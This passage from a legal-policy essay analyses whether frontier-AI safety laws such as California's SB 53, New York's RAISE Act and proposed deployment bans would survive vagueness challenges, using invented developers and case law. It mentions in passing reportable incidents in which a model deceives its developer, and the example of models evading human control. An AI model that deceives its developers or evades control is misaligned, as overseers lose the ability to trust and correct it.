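| Publish a safety plan and follow it | The plan may promise only "acceptable" risk | 95% |
| Report an event or a finding | Some events count only if they raised the risk of catastrophe | 90% |
| Do not deploy above a threshold stated in words, with civil fines | No threshold and no accepted method | 60% |
| The same ban, with prison for honest mistakes | A trap for people who act in good faith | 25% |
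| Do not deploy after an official or a judge orders a stop | Officials may treat similar models differently | 85% |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, so all three fall mainly in the table's two safest rows.

A duty to publish a plan and follow it is hard to challenge as vague because the developer writes the important terms. California requires the plan to explain how the developer uses "industry-consensus best practices", according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. A company that sees no consensus can probably say so in its plan. If the company later skips a test it promised to run, it cannot easily argue that it did not understand its own promise. The attorney general would have more trouble enforcing a promise to keep risk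 "acceptable", but a judge who found that promise too loose could dismiss the case without striking down the statute. Legislators gave the duty not to mislead people about risk a similar safeguard by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

The reporting duties mostly depend on events that have happened. During drafting, California's legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Only incidents in which a model deceives its developer still require an estimate of risk. New York's bill was looser. According to Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, it required a report within 72 hours of anything that could cause an "increased risk of critical harm". Read literally, this might cover a tiny increase. However, a developer in doubt can report the incident, as an importer of faulty appliances can.

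The ban on deployment is the only duty in the table where the developer's own estimate determines whether it has broken the law. The ban would still probably survive, because it applies to real conduct by a sophisticated company, the penalty is a fine, and many valid laws use the word "unreasonable". Judges also prefer to narrow a law or excuse one company rather than strike the law down. The forecast for survival is only 60 percent because no earlier case shows how courts treat a civil law that combines an undefined threshold with a danger that has no track record.

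If the same law sent people to prison for honest misjudgments, it would resemble the Pennsylvania abortion law in *Colautti*. Its defenders could still argue that a developer can wait or add safeguards, which a doctor often cannot do. Because of that argument, the table puts the law's chance of surviving at one in four rather than much lower.

### Stopping the next release

When a state fines a company for releasing a model last year, the company can complain that it had to guess what the law allowed. If the commerce secretary orders it to take a model offline by Friday, the company knows what to do, even if it thinks the secretary is wrong about the danger. Courts have accepted officials' forecasts in comparable settings, such as decisions to detain children before a hearing or keep people off planes.

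Licensing is similar because the developer asks for permission before it acts. Mark and Scher call the due process concerns about a licensing system for AI models "negligible", but they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Due process also requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person has a right to, so a company with a license would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one that had only applied.

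An order tells a company what it must do, but it doesn't ensure that officials treat companies equally. If two companies' models each helped 40 of 100 students complete a dangerous procedure, the secretary could block the model from the company that criticized her and ignore the other. Both companies would know what was required of them, but the treatment would still be arbitrary. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that the secretary give reasons and defend them at a hearing would let a judge ask why she had left the other model alone. The phrase "present or impending catastrophic risk" would not answer that question by itself, because it does not specify how large the risk must be. If the secretary had published a method for assessing risks and applied it to both models, the blocked company would find it much harder to claim that she had acted arbitrarily.

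The order itself must also be clear enough to obey. Several pending lawsuits show how hard it is to write one. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 rely on a California law against unfair competition and allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That law contains no threshold for AI risk, and a judge could not get one from the companies' leaders either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but he was talking about all of AI, and the phrase could cover many outcomes. The nonprofits want the companies to stop developing or deploying new models. Such an order would be drastic but fairly clear, except about when an update becomes a new model.

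Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida and eight other states have asked for more limited orders against OpenAI. Florida wants to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. A judge could check whether an overseer exists, though the order would have to specify who qualifies and what the overseer can veto. The other eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could run every available test and still not know whether it had obeyed, because people disagree about human values and no test could establish that a future model will respect them. This order would probably fail for the same reason as the one in *LabMD*, which required "reasonable" data security.

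### Three invented developers

Assume that New York had kept its ban and that the attorney general sues three companies for releasing dangerous models.

One company's staff found that its model raised the share of students who could complete a hazardous procedure from 10 percent to 60 percent, and that a simple trick defeated its safeguards nine times out of ten. Their lowest estimate of the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack was 1 in 200. They advised against release, but the managers released the model anyway.

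The managers would almost certainly lose a claim that the ban was vague as applied to them. Few people would call a 1 in 200 annual chance of mass death reasonable, especially after the company's own staff had objected. If the company challenged the whole ban, the government would cite *Holder* against it. Developers would do better to sue through a trade association before anyone had broken the law, as NetChoice did over California's Design Code.

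Another company asked five experts, who agreed about every test result but not about what attackers would do. Their estimates of the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. The middle estimate is 1 in 5,000, and the average is about 1 in 225 because the highest estimate accounts for most of it. The company added some safeguards and released the model. The attorney general has hired the expert who said 1 in 50.

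This company has the best vagueness claim. The law does not specify whether to use the median, the average or the highest risk estimate, and these differ by a factor of up to 100. Nor does it specify whether a risk of 1 in 5,000 is reasonable. A judge could avoid the constitutional question by deciding that the ban covers only a release that no reasonable developer would have made, much as the Texas Supreme Court read the medical exception in the state's abortion law. The company would then win and the ban would survive. If the judge instead let the jury choose among the experts, the company would have a strong argument that it lacked fair notice.

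The last company never tested its model. After the release, a university found the model helped students about as much as the managers' model did. The company argues that it could not have known, because it had no estimate. But it cannot show that it tried to follow the law and failed because of the wording. In *Boyce*, the Supreme Court treated willfully failing to look for a safer route like knowing that one existed.

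However, if the university had found nothing dangerous, the company would have complied with the ban by luck. The ban depends on how risky the model is, not on how carefully the developer checked, so the same carelessness can be legal or illegal depending on what someone else discovers later. The ban therefore gives developers no clear instruction to test.

### Stating the threshold as a number

A legislature could replace "unreasonable risk" with a number, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The law would then specify how much risk is too much. It would still leave open how to estimate the risk, but it would have only one of the two defects in *Johnson*.

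The company with five experts would still not know whether it complied, because the middle estimate, 1 in 5,000, is below the threshold and the average, 1 in 225, is above it. The law would also have to specify how to combine expert opinions and what to count. A company that releases ten versions of a model in a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an attack, has a total risk of about 1 in 500, so it would comply if the law counted each version separately but not if it counted them together.

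*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a threshold may also reward companies for producing artificially low estimates. A company could get such an estimate by choosing cautious-sounding experts who doubt the danger. An attorney general who suspected this would have to use another estimate, which would restart the argument over whose estimate counts.

### Listing the harms

The commenter's story about Grok shows that a list of harms is useful because it stops officials from treating whatever they dislike as a catastrophe. *Johnson* does not weigh against California's list, which only limits which harms count. The list in the residual clause caused confusion because judges had to infer a level of risk from it.

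A list that only gives examples can create the same vagueness problem as in *Johnson*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used such a list. Its definition, reproduced in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, covered models that were highly capable at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, "such as by" helping non-experts make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. A developer whose model was good at manipulating stock prices would have had to ask whether this was enough like the three examples. That uncertainty mattered less than it would in a ban, because the order only required reports and used a simple computing threshold until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria.

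The sponsors of SB 1047 also tried to clarify when an AI system meaningfully caused a disaster, which critics had said early drafts left too vague. LawAI reports that the sponsors excluded, for example, cases where the system merely produced information available elsewhere. That settles some cases, but however well a legislature describes the harm, it still has to address how likely the harm must be.

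### Measuring computing power or ability

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, partly because officials can verify it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls such thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". But Curl asks whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the computing power used to train the original. SB 53 seems to require this, though that figure isn't always public. Alibaba, for instance, did not disclose how much it used to train its Qwen models.

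Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 operations fine-tuning a model and thinks the original training took between 5 × 10^25 and 12 × 10^25. The total could be above or below SB 53's threshold of 10^26, and the company cannot find out which. Curl notes that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning. He suggests limiting the term to companies with a substantial AI development business, though "substantial" would bring back some vagueness.

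He also raises distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets similar abilities with much less computing power. According to the National Law Review, New York's 2025 text covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, so a legislature can address at least part of this problem in a single sentence.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that models with identical abilities may face different rules under a computing threshold. This may make the threshold unwise, but it doesn't make it vague. The unequal treatment also isn't arbitrary enforcement in the sense of *Kolender*, because no official chooses which models to exempt.

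A trigger based on a model's abilities would track the danger more closely. But *Legal Considerations* explains that abilities are much harder to measure than computing power, and that developers generally cannot measure them until they have trained the model. Such a trigger could therefore govern release but not the start of training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for a much more precise definition of dangerous models before any binding rules, but none of the approaches it considered seemed fully satisfying. A legislature can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying a test with a fixed procedure and passing score.

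Neither trigger makes a vague duty that follows it any clearer. A law may use a precise number to identify the covered companies and then require them to prevent "unreasonable risk". *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes computing thresholds as the most popular way to decide which models to regulate, and adds that it was still unclear what to require of those models' developers.

### Requiring knowledge

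The ban could apply only if the company knew that its model posed an unreasonable risk. This would protect the company with divided experts if it honestly believed the lower estimates. The managers who overrode their staff would still be liable.

Requiring that a company act knowingly would leave unclear what it had to know. It might know that the chance of an attack was 1 in 5,000 without knowing whether the law considers that risk unreasonable. Requiring proof that it knew it was breaking the law would solve this problem, but few companies would then be liable. Neither requirement would do much to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

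It would also protect a company that never tested, unless the law treated a willful failure to investigate as knowledge. Someone would then have to decide how much testing is enough to avoid willful ignorance, which is again a question of degree.

### Judging the care taken

A law could require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes instead of banning risky models. A court would then examine what the developer did, without having to determine the true risk. A company that never tested its model would clearly violate this duty whether or not the model was dangerous, at least if its competitors tested theirs. Justice Jackson recommended this kind of standard in *Boyce*, and the court in the Wyndham case accepted a similar one.

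The estimate of risk still matters, but less often. If an attack would cause $10 billion in harm, a filter that halves the risk for $20,000 a year would be worth buying on four of the five experts' estimates. A redesign that also halves the risk but costs $50 million a year would be worth it only on the highest estimate. So the duty is fairly clear about cheap precautions, and the experts' disagreement matters mostly for expensive ones. A ban on unreasonable risk doesn't give the company even this partial guidance, because the company has to judge the total risk that remains after every precaution.

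Its main weakness is that little industry practice exists. Curl expects a reasonableness standard to follow what companies already do, which raises the minimum but gives no company a reason to exceed it. He recommends that the responsible agencies publish guidance on, for example, acceptable error rates and how well safeguards must resist attempts to defeat them. A developer could then compare its test results with published figures.

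The timing of such guidance matters for vagueness. Cahill reported xAI's complaint that Colorado's AI law left the attorney general to define key terms in later rules. A company can fairly complain if its duty begins before those rules exist. *Legal Considerations* estimates that federal agencies take from several months to several years to finish a rule. It also notes that when the United States restricted exports of supercomputers by their processing speed, ordinary computers became so fast that the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly.

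If an agency listed the required tests and the safeguards for each result, developers would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the agency would have done so when it wrote the list. But the list would go out of date, and until the agency revised it, a developer could lawfully release a model that was dangerous in a way none of the tests measured.
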